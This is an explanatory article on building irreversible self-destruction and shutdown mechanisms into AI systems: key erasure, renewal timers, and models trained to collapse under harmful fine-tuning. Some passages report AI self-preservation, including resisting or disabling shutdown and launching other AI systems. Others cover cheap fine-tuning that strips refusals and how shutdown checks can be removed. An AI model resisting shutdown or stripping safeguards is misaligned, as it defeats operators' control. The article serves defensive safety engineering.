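# Irreversible self-destruction mechanisms in AI systems

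## What counts as irreversible self-destruction in an AI system?

An irreversible self-destruction mechanism is a function built into an AI system that, once it runs, leaves the operators with no practical way to restore the system. It might erase the key to an encrypted model, overwrite the model's files, or ruin the chips the model runs on. The idea is older than AI. Makers of security hardware have long sold devices that erase their secret keys when someone forces the case open. The mechanism is called "self-destruction" because it is part of the system, but the AI need not decide to end itself, since a timer, a sensor or a person can trigger the function. An engineer deleting a model by hand does not count, because the deletion is not a function built into the system.

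### The parts of a trained model

A trained model of the kind behind today's chatbots is stored on disk as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training runs the model on huge amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its output. RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, argues in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the weights deserve more protection than any other part because they are the product of all the computing power, data and technique used in training. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models.

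To run a model, a computer needs more than the weights. It also needs the architecture (the design that fixes how the numbers combine), code that carries out the arithmetic, and chips fast enough to do it. All of this costs little compared with training. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, makes a general model good at one firm's work. It changes the same weights that hold everything else the model can do.

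Encryption scrambles a file using a secret number called a key, and recovering the original requires either having the key or guessing it. Commonly used keys are 256 bits long, so there are about 10^77 possibilities. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would take about 10^51 years, on average, to find the right one. This estimate holds only if the cipher is sound. In the July draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) say that encryption is only as hard to break as the key or the cipher, whichever is weaker. Recovering a file of several terabytes can therefore depend on having a 32-byte key.

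In a hypothetical case, a power utility runs a model on its own servers, fine-tuned on years of operating records. The model reads grid data, forecasts demand and suggests to control-room staff which lines to switch. Its weights are stored encrypted on the servers' disks. The only copy of the key is in a tamper-resistant device that unlocks the weights when the servers start, although many operators would also keep a spare. The utility keeps one offline backup, a drive holding the same encrypted file, in a safe at another site. The backup protects against fire and disk failure but not against loss of the key, because decrypting it requires the same key.

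### Emergency measures in order of severity

If the model began to misbehave, the utility could respond in several ways. They differ in what survives.

| Measure | What happens at the utility | What it takes to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Staff cap the number of requests or close the model to some users | Lifting the cap |
| Suspend | The servers freeze the model and save both its weights and its working state | Resuming where it stopped |
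| Shut down | The servers stop; the weights stay on disk, the working state may go | Restarting from the file |
| Lock, key kept | The servers stop and the security device refuses to unlock the weights | An order to the device |
| Erase the weights or destroy the key | The file is gone, or nobody can read it | A surviving copy that someone can read, or retraining |
| Destroy the hardware | The servers, and perhaps the security device, are scrap | New machines, plus weights and a key from elsewhere |

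At the mild end, *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for how developers should respond to incidents, recommends that they build the capacity to restrict a model quickly for some users or some functions. It treats emergency shutdown as a separate case. In the second row, "working state" means whatever the system was in the middle of, such as the contents of a conversation or a half-finished plan. The first clause in the fourth row is necessary because a readable copy of a running model's weights is normally in the servers' memory, so locking the file on disk does not stop the model.

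In the first four rows, the utility only has to decide to bring the model back, because it can do so from the system's own parts. From the fifth row on, it needs something the mechanism failed to reach. The last row is the most violent but not always the most final. If someone smashes every server but spares the security device and the drive in the safe, the utility can buy new servers and carry on. Erasing the key prevents recovery even if every machine still runs.

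### Irreversible for whom, and at what price

Destruction of data is irreversible only relative to the effort someone puts into recovering it. Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft guide defines sanitisation as a process that makes access to stored data "infeasible for a given level of effort", and NIST repeated the wording when it released the final version in September 2025. The lightest method in the draft, clear, stops someone who has only the device's ordinary commands. The two stronger methods, purge and destroy, must also stop a state-of-the-art laboratory.

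That guide is about keeping strangers out. Self-destruction has to stop the owner from recovering the system, which is harder because the owner knows where the backups are, employs people who understand the system and may badly want it back. An exact definition therefore has to specify an actor. Each route *r* by which that actor could get the system behaving as it did before, such as a backup, a spare key, a helpful supplier or retraining, has a cost *c(r)* and a time *t(r)*. The destruction is irreversible for the actor if every route has *c(r)* > *C* or *t(r)* > *T*, where *C* is the most the actor could pay and *T* is the longest it could wait.

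Even in ordinary fine-tuning, reversibility depends on whether a copy of the original weights exists. *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (2026) considers a model *f₀*, with core weights *θ*, that further training turns into *f₁*. It calls the change structurally irreversible if no general procedure can recover *f₀*'s behaviour from *f₁* without access to *θ*. Recovery is difficult because the same weights encode many behaviours, and new training becomes entangled with the old. But a firm that saved *θ* beforehand can undo the change by copying a file, so inspecting *f₁* alone can't show whether the change is permanent.

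Three awkward cases test the definition.

Suppose a utility keeps its AI system's encrypted weights on its servers and a backup on a drive in a safe, with the key held in a security device. If the self-destruction mechanism deletes the weights from the servers, staff can copy the backup across and unlock it with the device, so the result is an outage. If the mechanism erases the key instead, both copies become unreadable at once. Erasing the key is therefore harder to reverse, although deleting the weights looks more drastic.

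Suppose the device's supplier kept a copy of the key, an arrangement known as escrow. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that a key held outside the device, through backup or escrow, could later bring the data back, and they advise against relying on key destruction unless the organisation is confident about where all the copies went. The model is recoverable if a contract or a court can make the supplier hand over the key, but not if the supplier has gone bankrupt and wiped its records. While the copy exists, the model is locked, because someone still has the key even though the utility no longer controls its use. A forgotten copy can't be used to recover the model until somebody finds it.

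The hardest case to classify is a model that its developer could retrain for $50 million. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes how the know-how behind a model is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Erasing a key to destroy the weights leaves all of this intact. A large technology company can pay $50 million to retrain, so the destruction is only a costly interruption if the company can also wait, but it is final for a small company that can't afford retraining.

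The answer also changes over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If that trend continued, and if computing were the only cost, the $50 million would fall to about $18 million after one year and $6 million after two. Both assumptions are optimistic, since staff and data do not get cheaper at that rate. The new model would also have different weights, because training involves chance, and an operator in a safety-critical industry would have to test it from scratch. The power utility might recover more easily than the developer. If it can obtain the original general model again and still has its operating records, it only needs to repeat the fine-tuning.

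A self-destruction mechanism can be irreversible for a model's owner and still have no effect on the thief it was meant to stop. If an intruder has already copied the utility's weights in readable form, erasing the key means the utility loses the model while the intruder keeps it. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Openly released models raise the same difficulty because, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out, nobody can recall them.

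### Off-switch and kill switch

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, give the clearest terms for this distinction. An off-switch suspends a system and stores its weights and state, while a kill-switch destroys it. They use the distinction to answer whether the law could still require a way of stopping a future AI system that had legal rights, after prominent figures such as Yoshua Bengio and Mustafa Suleyman had worried that rights would prevent this. Suspension would restrict the system's liberty, as the law already does to people in quarantine, whereas deletion would end its existence. As evidence that storage is affordable, they cite Anthropic's commitment to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company lasts. The distinction is useful even to someone who thinks it is a mistake to talk of AI rights, because it depends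 only on whether the weights and state survive.

Alexander and Simon add that a suspension which becomes permanent is equivalent to deletion. They are considering the suspended system, for which never resuming may be no different from not existing. Under the definition above, the two differ because an operator can still restart a model that has been stored for thirty years, but not one whose key has been destroyed. Someone has to pay for storage, though, and if the company folds and the disks are scrapped, the suspension becomes irreversible without anyone having chosen that.

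Most writers use the words more loosely. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), an early formal treatment, models a human who can press a robot's off switch and a robot that can disable it. It examines whether the robot has an incentive to leave the switch alone, but not whether the robot can be turned back on. *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues, 2026), an explainer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats "kill switch" and "emergency shutdown system" as synonyms. Its examples range from temporarily blocking a single internet address to cutting the power to a data centre, and an operator could undo either. Legislators use the term at least as loosely. Readers can therefore infer little from "kill switch" alone about whether a system can be restored, and "shutdown" and "irreversible self-destruction" are safer terms.

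### Trigger, authorisation, action, scope

A self-destruction mechanism has four parts, and each can go wrong separately.

The trigger is the event that starts the process, such as an officer's command, a case being forced open, a failed software check, or the loss of a regular signal. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) uses "shutdown safety valve" for any mechanism that shuts a system down automatically under some condition. Conitzer sees a particular difficulty when the condition is a dangerously high level of general capability. Many goals give an AI a reason to preserve itself, and a system that meets this condition may already be able to prevent its shutdown. He discusses the unorthodox remedy of making its own shutdown the AI's primary goal, but acknowledges that the system might first launch other powerful AI systems to make sure that the shutdown succeeds.

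Mechanisms differ in who must authorise their use. A fully automatic mechanism needs nobody's approval, while others may need approval from one manager or from several people independently. Ji and colleagues note that the people with technical control need not be the model's owner or developer, since a cloud provider or network operator may have that control instead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as open questions which authorities should control a national or international off switch, and how to secure it against human hackers or a misaligned AI that uses it to shut down other AI systems. Hijacking a reversible switch causes an outage, but if the switch is destructive, the owner can lose the model.

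The destructive action is the step that does the damage, such as erasing a key, overwriting a file or burning out a circuit. It is also the easiest part to replace. For example, a designer can turn a self-destruction mechanism into a shutdown mechanism by locking the system and keeping the key instead of erasing it, without changing the trigger or the authorisation.

Scope is the set of copies, keys and machines that the action reaches. Ji and colleagues contrast disconnecting one chip with disconnecting a whole data centre, and expect more collateral damage as scope grows. Too narrow a scope also fails, because one missed copy can keep a dangerous model running. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks how far AI could spread before an off switch became infeasible. Self-destruction has the same limit, because it cannot reach copies on machines outside its control.

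Suppose the utility's engineers propose a mechanism that is triggered when the model's software fails a check. If two of three named officers approve, the security device is ordered to erase its key, which makes both the file on the servers and the backup in the safe unreadable. If the engineers first give the backup its own key, held at the other site, the utility can recover the model after the same mechanism runs, with a drive across town and about a day without the model.

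## How can code and model weights be made unrecoverable?

Software methods for making a model unrecoverable change different amounts of stored data. Deleting a file changes an index entry, overwriting it changes every byte, and destroying its encryption key changes 32 bytes. These amounts are a poor guide to whether the model can be recovered, because it can survive in storage the method doesn't affect.

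### Deleting and overwriting the weights

When someone deletes a file, the operating system normally removes its entry from the disk's index, which records where the contents are stored, and marks the space as free. The contents stay on the disk until other data overwrites them, and until then recovery software can often reassemble them by reading the disk directly. If the utility deletes its weights and then stops its servers, nothing is left running to overwrite the freed space, so the weights may survive for months. Many solid-state drives clear freed space automatically, but the drive controls the timing, so the operator can't rely on it.

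Databases have the same weakness. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) tested deletion from the stored memory of AI agents. The researchers planted 35 secrets in conversations, had the system delete them, and then gave every file to a simulated attacker. After ordinary deletion, all 35 were still in unused pages of the database. The attacker also restored deleted search vectors (lists of numbers that let the agent find memories by meaning) and identified 26 of the secrets from them. The experiment used short text records, not model weights.

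Overwriting replaces the stored contents. If the utility's weights take up one terabyte and the disk writes 2 gigabytes per second, one pass takes a little over eight minutes. Older practice called for several passes, sometimes as many as 39, and 39 passes would take the utility more than five hours. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against this because the extra passes add very little protection. They say that overwriting typically hinders recovery even in a state-of-the-art laboratory, if it reaches the data.

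Overwriting a file often doesn't make it unrecoverable on flash storage, which includes solid-state drives. Flash cells wear out, so the drive spreads its writes across them and controls which cells hold which data. When the computer overwrites part of a file, the drive usually puts the new data in fresh cells and clears the old ones later. It also keeps spare capacity that the computer can't address. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of cells, of which the user can access 900. Overwriting all 900 could leave old data in the other 124.

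Many drives have a sanitise command that reaches all the cells, including the spare ones. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that users may have no way of knowing how a drive carries out the command, so the operator has to trust the manufacturer. Physical damage isn't a reliable substitute either. They note that shooting a hole through a drive may leave parts of it readable in a laboratory.

Eight minutes is also a long time in an emergency. If someone cuts the power halfway through the erasure, half the weights remain. They would not run as they are, but the utility's model was adapted from a general model that other people have. Someone with a copy of that model could use it to replace the missing weights and might get a working system, though probably a worse one.

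### Removing the code that loads the model

Before a model can run, a program called a loader must read the weights from disk, decrypt them, arrange them as the architecture requires and copy them to the accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic. Deleting the loader prevents the model from starting again, but it doesn't affect a copy that is already running, and it leaves the weights intact.

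Disabling the loader is the weakest of the methods. If the weights are in a common file format, engineers can download a replacement. If the developer used a private format, they would have to rebuild the loader from documentation or by trial and error, which might take days or weeks but would cost far less than training. Corrupting the loader can be worse for the operator than deleting it, because a damaged loader might put some of the weights in the wrong place and still start the model. Control-room staff would then receive bad advice from a system that appears to work.

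The exception is a loader that contains the only copy of a secret, such as the decryption key for the weights. Removing that loader amounts to destroying the key.

### Destroying the key

Destroying the encryption key, which the standards call cryptographic erase, leaves the weights in place but makes them unreadable. Ransomware works the same way, except that the attacker keeps a copy of the key to sell.

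In practice the utility's "key" would usually be two keys, which work together as follows:

1. When staff install the model, software generates a random 256-bit data key and encrypts the weights with it before writing them to disk.
2. The security device generates a second key, the wrapping key, and encrypts the data key with it. The wrapped data key can sit on the disk beside the weights, because nobody can use it without the device.
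3. When the servers start, they send the wrapped data key to the device. The device checks that the request is authorised, unwraps the data key and returns it, and the servers decrypt the weights into memory.
4. On receiving an erase command, the device overwrites the wrapping key in its own storage and reports the result.

After the last step, the disk still holds a terabyte of encrypted weights and a wrapped data key, but the device can no longer decrypt either. Having two keys normally lets the utility replace the wrapping key without encrypting the terabyte again. Chandramouli and Hibbard accept erasing either key as cryptographic erase, but if the wrapping key is the one erased, the wrapping has to be as strong as the protection the owner wants from the erasure.

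Overwriting a 32-byte key at 2 gigabytes per second takes 16 nanoseconds. The full command takes longer, but Chandramouli and Hibbard say it still takes only a fraction of a second. This speed is useful against an intruder, but it also means that a mistaken key erasure finishes before anyone can react. An engineer who notices that a file is being overwritten by mistake can cut the power and save part of it.

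Zeroization means overwriting a key inside a security device with zeros, ones or random data. It is routine in commercial hardware. FIPS 140-3, the NIST standard for cryptographic devices and software used by US federal departments, has four security levels. According to SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained*, a security vendor's guide, a Level 3 device must make physical access to its secrets difficult and must zeroize them if it detects tampering. The guide also describes Level 3 as common for devices that guard the keys of certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites. The utility could therefore buy this part of a self-destruction mechanism ready-made. But the rating covers only the device, and the utility could still have a spare key stored elsewhere.

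### When key destruction counts as sanitisation

Under NIST's guide, cryptographic erase can qualify as a purge, which must make recovery infeasible even for a state-of-the-art laboratory. In their draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend considering it when the owner encrypted all the data before storing it, knows where the keys are, can erase every copy of them and can identify the right command. They rule it out if sensitive data was on the device before encryption began and nobody sanitised the device first, or if nobody knows whether that happened. For cloud storage, cryptographic erase may be the only purge available, because the customer can't reach the physical disks.

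Chandramouli and Hibbard's final version, published in September 2025, widened the types of key that an owner may erase and clarified when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable. According to BitRaser, a vendor of data-erasure software, the final text requires a security strength of at least 128 bits. The owner must also erase related keys, including any that could be used to derive the data key again, and keep a detailed record of the operation.

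If the cipher is sound, even a much faster computer won't make guessing the key practical, because erasing one bit in a conventional computer takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. Even if a machine spent only that much on each guess, trying half of the 2^256 possible keys would take more than two trillion times the energy that the Sun will give off in its remaining five billion years or so. A large quantum computer could in principle cut the search to about 2^128 steps, but at a billion billion steps a second, that would still take around ten trillion years.

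These figures assume that the key is random, which is why Chandramouli and Hibbard tell buyers to check the quality of the random numbers used to make it. If a faulty generator can produce only 2^40 different keys, a computer that tests ten million a second can try them all in about 30 hours. The key would still be 256 bits long, and nothing about the encrypted file would reveal the fault.

Confirming that an erasure worked is also hard. Encrypted weights look like random numbers whether or not the key still exists, so the operator can't check by inspecting the disk and has to rely on the device's report. Chandramouli and Hibbard include a sample vendor statement for an imaginary drive that finds a defect where it stores a key. The drive tries to rewrite that spot, carries on, and reports success if everything else went well. Because a copy of the key might survive in the damaged cells, they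 advise buyers to ask how a product handles such errors.

A mathematical proof does not close this gap. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes a way for a device to prove that it has correctly altered its own model to forget certain data, without revealing the weights. The proof does not cover secure erasure of the earlier model, and *ZK-APEX* acknowledges that an archived copy may persist on the device. Similarly, a signed report from the utility's security device could prove that the device ran the erase command, but not that no other copy of the key existed.

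### What must hold for the loss to be final

Destroying the encryption keys makes model weights unrecoverable only if the weights were never stored unencrypted, no usable copy of a key survives, no readable weights remain in memory, and nobody has a readable backup. Ordinary operations can break any of these conditions.

**Weights stored before encryption.** Training programs periodically save their progress in files called checkpoints, so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. If the utility's contractor fine-tuned the model on a machine with unencrypted disks, the last checkpoint is a readable copy of the model. Encrypting the file later may not help, since flash storage can retain the old version in cells the computer can no longer access. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), which studies how to remove the influence of particular training data from a model, cautions that redacting data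 from one store does not prove it has been erased from backups, caches, checkpoints or other by-products.

Self-encrypting drives avoid part of the problem because they encrypt everything in their designated areas from the start, and the user can't turn this off. But once staff unlock a drive, the computer receives readable data, and any file someone copies to an ordinary disk arrives unencrypted.

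**Surviving keys.** Losing a key by accident is disastrous for most organisations, so their procedures guard against it. As a result, the first command to erase a key may not permanently destroy anything. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* covers backup, archiving and key recovery. Operators often run security devices in pairs that share keys, so that one can take over if the other fails. Cloud key services often delay a deletion by a week or more in case the customer reconsiders.

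Replacing a wrapping key can leave the data key recoverable from old backups. Suppose the utility changes its wrapping key every year but keeps the same data key. Last year's disk backup contains the data key wrapped with last year's wrapping key. Anyone with a surviving copy of that wrapping key can use it to unwrap the data key in the backup and decrypt this year's weights. Chandramouli and Hibbard therefore tell buyers to find out what a drive does with earlier wrapped copies of the data key. They are also wary of software-only encryption, because these products typically keep their keys in the file system or elsewhere on the same storage, where other software can reach them. Unless the organisation is confident that it can protect the keys and destroy every copy, they recommend combining key destruction with another method.

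Erasing the wrapping key leaves readable weights in a running server's memory, along with the data key if the server holds it. An engineer with sufficient access or an intruder could still save the weights an hour later. The mechanism therefore has to stop the servers too. The simplest way is to cut the power, since ordinary working memory then loses its contents in seconds at room temperature, or more slowly if someone chills the chips.

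Even then, a server that crashed earlier may have saved its memory to disk for engineers to study, and an operating system that ran short of space may have moved some of the data in memory to disk.

Some chips can process data in a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia built such an area into its H100 accelerator. At the time, most designs did not extend the protection across several accelerators, as a large model would need, and outsiders had done little testing. Independent testers had found numerous potential vulnerabilities in similar areas of ordinary processors. This protection makes it harder to copy weights out of memory, but the operator still has to clear the memory.

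**Forgotten backups and derived copies.** A backup encrypted with the destroyed key is harmless, as with the drive in the utility's safe. The danger is a copy made for another purpose, such as running a test server, giving a demonstration or helping a supplier investigate a fault. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), on privacy tests for AI models, counts weights among releases that nobody can withdraw, even when they go to a single known partner.

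Engineers often also make a compressed copy of a model that runs on cheaper machines, and this copy may do most of what the original did. The memory experiment in *Forget the Lineage* is a rough parallel. Encrypting the stored records and destroying the keys made what was left in the database useless. But the AI had already written summaries and lists of facts from the conversations, and destroying the keys didn't affect these because they weren't encrypted with those keys. They still revealed the exact secret in 14 of the 35 cases and its topic in 22.

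Because all four conditions must hold, small doubts about each add up. In a hypothetical case where the utility was 90% sure of each condition, and the conditions were independent, it could be only about 66% sure that the loss was final. An operator that wants certainty has to do most of the work before any emergency, by tracking every copy and key from the day the model arrives.

### Systems that expire unless someone renews them

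All the methods so far require a command. A system can instead be designed to stop unless it keeps receiving a renewal signal, so that it stops even if the operator has lost contact with it. Suppose the utility's supplier sends the model a short message every hour, signed with a secret key and valid for 24 hours. The system checks each message's signature and expiry time, and stops if the latest message expires before another arrives.

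Let *L* be how long each message is valid and *r* the interval between messages. Once the supplier stops sending messages, the model runs for at most *L*, here 24 hours. If the network fails, the model keeps running for at least *L* − *r*, here 23 hours. A shorter *L* stops a dangerous model sooner, but it also means a shorter network fault can stop a safe one.

The expiry time stops someone from replaying an old message indefinitely, but only if the system has a clock that an administrator can't turn back. If the check is a few lines in an ordinary program, anyone who controls the server can remove them. In a stronger design, the security device makes the check and unwraps the data key only if the message is valid. That alone would not stop a model already in memory, so the servers also have to shut down when the message expires. Tying the weights to the chip would go further, but Reuel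 and colleagues say it is an open research question how to ensure that code and weights run only with a licence that the chip itself verifies.

A missed message destroys the model if the device erases its wrapping key when time runs out and no other copy of the key exists. If the device only refuses to unlock the weights, the model shuts down until a new message brings it back.

In a third design, the device never stores the wrapping key permanently. The supplier sends the key with each renewal, and the device erases it on expiry. The utility can't restore the model by itself, but the supplier can as long as it keeps a copy of the key. If the supplier loses that copy, the expiry becomes permanent.

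A designer can also set separate deadlines, so that the device locks the weights after, say, 24 hours without a signal and erases the key only after 90 days. The first deadline can be short because a mistake causes only an outage, while the second gives staff three months to repair a broken connection. If the backup at the other site has its own key, the utility could recover even after the second deadline, unless the same timer controls that key too.

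## Can a model be trained to break when someone retrains it for harm?

A renewal signal or a key in a security device works only on machines that run the check or contain the device. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them to a computer that has neither. The developer can no longer stop, lock or change those copies, so any protection that still works after release has to be in the weights.

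Developers train most chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but this protection is easy to remove. In harmful fine-tuning, someone trains the model further on dangerous questions paired with helpful answers until it stops refusing. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites an experiment in which ten examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo stop refusing through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service.

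The developer of a self-destructing model trains it in advance so that harmful fine-tuning also ruins its general abilities, while ordinary fine-tuning works as usual. Someone who removes its refusals is left with a model that produces nonsense. Researchers have made this work in fairly small models against many of the attacks they tried. But only the retrained copy breaks, and the attacker still has the original file.

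### Task blocking

The name comes from *Self-Destructing Models*, by Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023). They argued that export controls, licences and restricted access stop working once a model's weights are in circulation. Meta, for example, gave Llama only to applicants who had agreed to its terms, but the weights leaked onto file-sharing sites. Filters that scan a model's output don't solve the problem either, because a user who has the code can delete them.

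Their proposal, task blocking, aims only to remove the advantage an attacker gets from starting with the released model instead of random weights. Suppose the attacker has *n* examples of a harmful task. Let *A* be the best performance the attacker can reach by fine-tuning the released model on those examples, after trying many training settings, and let *R* be the best performance the attacker can reach in the same way from the same model with random weights. The developer has blocked the task if the advantage, *A* − *R*, is zero or less, because the attacker could then do at least as well by starting from scratch. Blocking gives little protection if the task is easy to learn from scratch, or if the attacker has enough examples to train a random model to do it.

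Henderson and colleagues' training method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), rehearses the attack over and over:

1. Fine-tune a temporary copy of the model on the harmful task for several steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how well the copy performs the task.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the copy would have done worse, while keeping the original good at a permitted task.

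If a model always answers yes-or-no questions wrongly, an attacker can get the right answers by reversing its output. The simulated attacker therefore also corrects for reversed answers, so that the training can't succeed by teaching the model to be reliably wrong.

The experiment used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and a collection of professional biographies. Identifying a person's profession was the permitted task, and identifying their gender was the blocked one. The researchers first had to replace every pronoun with "they" or "their", because otherwise even a random model could learn to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. After 50,000 rounds of MLAC, they attacked the model by searching over 50 combinations of training settings, and repeated the search six times. The blocked model learned to identify gender about as badly as a random one at every amount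 of data they tried, and it could still identify professions. An older method, which removes information about gender without rehearsing the attack, made no apparent difference once the attacker fine-tuned the model. Rehearsing attacks of 16 steps was enough for MLAC to resist attacks of up to 1,000 steps.

Henderson and colleagues demonstrated this on one narrow task and warned against over-confidence in the result. The developer has to know the harmful task in advance and collect data for it. Blocking removes only the model's head start on that task, so the model isn't broken in general.

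### Setting two gradients against each other

Wang and colleagues' method, SEAM, aims for a general collapse. It relies on the way training changes a model's weights. The loss is a single number that measures the model's errors on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Each training step lowers the loss by multiplying the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracting the result from the weights.

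SEAM uses two gradients. The harmful gradient is computed on dangerous questions with helpful answers, and an attacker's training would follow it. The benign gradient is computed on ordinary questions and answers. SEAM moves the weights to a position where the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions, so a training step that reduces the harmful loss increases the benign loss.

A made-up model with two weights shows the effect. Suppose the harmful gradient is (2, 1) and the attacker's learning rate is 0.1, so one step changes the weights by (−0.2, −0.1). For a small step, the change in a loss is roughly the sum of each weight's gradient times that weight's change. The harmful loss therefore changes by about 2 × (−0.2) + 1 × (−0.1) = −0.5.

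If the benign gradient is (1, 2), the benign loss changes by 1 × (−0.2) + 2 × (−0.1) = −0.4, so the attacker's step also makes the model slightly better at ordinary work. Now suppose SEAM has moved the weights to a point where the harmful gradient is the same but the benign gradient is (−1, −2). The same step still reduces the harmful loss by 0.5, but it raises the benign loss by 0.4.

SEAM measures the angle between the gradients by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In the example, it falls from 0.8 to −0.8. The arithmetic covers only one small step, but a real attack takes hundreds, and both gradients change along the way. Only experiments can show whether the gradients stay opposed for long enough.

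The cosine is one of three terms in SEAM's own training loss:

total loss = unlearning loss + *α* × utility loss + *β* × cosine similarity

The unlearning term pushes the model away from harmful answers. An attacker therefore needs more training steps to restore them, and each extra step damages the model further. The utility term trains the model to refuse the same dangerous questions, using refusals that Wang and colleagues took from GPT-4o. They set *α* to 1 and *β* to 0.01.

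The researchers also removed each term in turn. Without the utility term, the model's general performance was close to guessing even before an attack. Without the unlearning term, the collapse was weaker. Without the cosine term, attacks hardly affected general ability, so the self-destruction comes from the opposed gradients.

### Training SEAM without the Hessian

To reduce the cosine, SEAM has to account for how each gradient's direction would change if the weights changed. That information is in the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, the table would have 49 billion billion entries.

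SEAM avoids this because it only needs to know how each gradient changes along one direction. It moves the weights a tiny distance *ε* in that direction, calculates the gradient again, and divides the difference by *ε*. Let *h*(*θ*) be the harmful gradient at weights *θ*, *b*(*θ*) the benign gradient, and *c* their cosine similarity. Let *ĥ* and *b̂* be the same gradients scaled to length 1. The estimated gradient of the cosine is

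[*h*(*θ* + *εu*) − *h*(*θ*)] / (*ε*|*h*|) + [*b*(*θ* + *εv*) − *b*(*θ*)] / (*ε*|*b*|)

where *u* = *b̂* − *cĥ* and *v* = *ĥ* − *cb̂*. The direction *u* is the part of the benign gradient at right angles to the harmful one, and *v* is the reverse. Each training step therefore needs four gradient calculations for this term.

Wang and colleagues prove that the main part of the error shrinks in proportion to *ε*. But if *ε* is too small, rounding erases the difference between two nearly equal gradients. They used 0.001. When *ε* was a millionth, or a hundredth or more, either the model lost ability before any attack or the collapse was weaker. The cosine term roughly tripled the training time, but the developer only has to do this training once.

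### What SEAM did under attack

The main tests used Llama2-7b, a chat model from Meta with 7 billion weights. Wang and colleagues trained it with SEAM for 500 steps, using 4,000 harmful and 4,000 benign examples. They then attacked it by fine-tuning it for 250 steps on 1,000 different harmful examples. They used an automatic classifier to score harmfulness from 0 to 100. The general score is the average on four multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, where random guessing would score about 25. Before any attack, the protected model's general score was 50.8, compared with 51.6 for the unprotected model.

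The table gives averages over 20 runs of the attack at each learning rate.

| Attacker's learning rate | Unprotected: harmfulness | Unprotected: general score | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: general score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 0.00008 | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

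The unprotected model became harmful and kept its abilities. At learning rates up to 0.00008, the protected model lost some ability but mostly kept refusing, so its resistance to retraining was what protected it. It collapsed only in the two strongest attacks. When asked about poisons for an assassination, it refused after the attack at 0.00005, but after the attack at 0.0001 it produced a string of commas and words such as "to", "the" and "can".

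A developer can't foresee every kind of misuse, so Wang and colleagues also trained SEAM on seven categories of harm and attacked it with data from the others. After the strongest attack, the protected model had a harmfulness score of 0.0 and a general score of 26.6, compared with 77.5 and 48.9 for the unprotected model. The weakest attack was more effective than the strong ones, leaving the protected model with a harmfulness score of 11.7 and a general score of 49.7.

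Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10 while its general score is above 30. By that rule, this attack succeeded, although it had much less effect than the same attack on the unprotected model (27.1). Two results on other models also meet both thresholds. A Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights reached a harmfulness of 17.5 and a general score of 40.4 at one learning rate, and one with 8 billion reached 12.6 and 35.5 at another.

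The line is somewhat arbitrary, and the classifier is unreliable on nonsense. One collapsed model scored 52.5 for harmfulness, even though its general score of 25.7 was about what guessing would get. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the Llama2-7b answers instead, the protected model scored between 0 and 2 across the same range of attacks. SEAM clearly makes harmful fine-tuning much less effective on models of 3 to 8 billion weights, but as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, it is unknown whether it works on very large ones.

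### Three other ways to make a model collapse

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, choose the form of the collapse in advance. The developer picks a word, such as "error", and trains the model so that a step of harmful training would make it more likely to produce that word whatever the input. With *h* again as the harmful gradient, the training minimises

alignment loss(*θ*) + *λ* × collapse loss(*θ* − *αh*)

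The first term is ordinary safety training. The second calculates where the weights would be after one harmful training step of size *α*, and measures how far the model with those weights is from answering "error" to everything. Like MLAC, CTRAP simulates the attack during training, but it is designed to make the model fail at every task.

After fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples, Google's Gemma2-9B had a harmfulness score of 11.3 with CTRAP, compared with 65.5 with ordinary safety training alone. Averaged over three models and two kinds of attack, the scores were 4.0 and 25.1. CTRAP's protection weakened as the attack grew, with Gemma2-9B's score rising from 2.5 at 300 examples to 11.3 at 500. Yi and colleagues assume a company that fine-tunes models for its customers on its own servers. This setting is easier to defend than released weights because the attacker chooses the data but not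 the learning rate.

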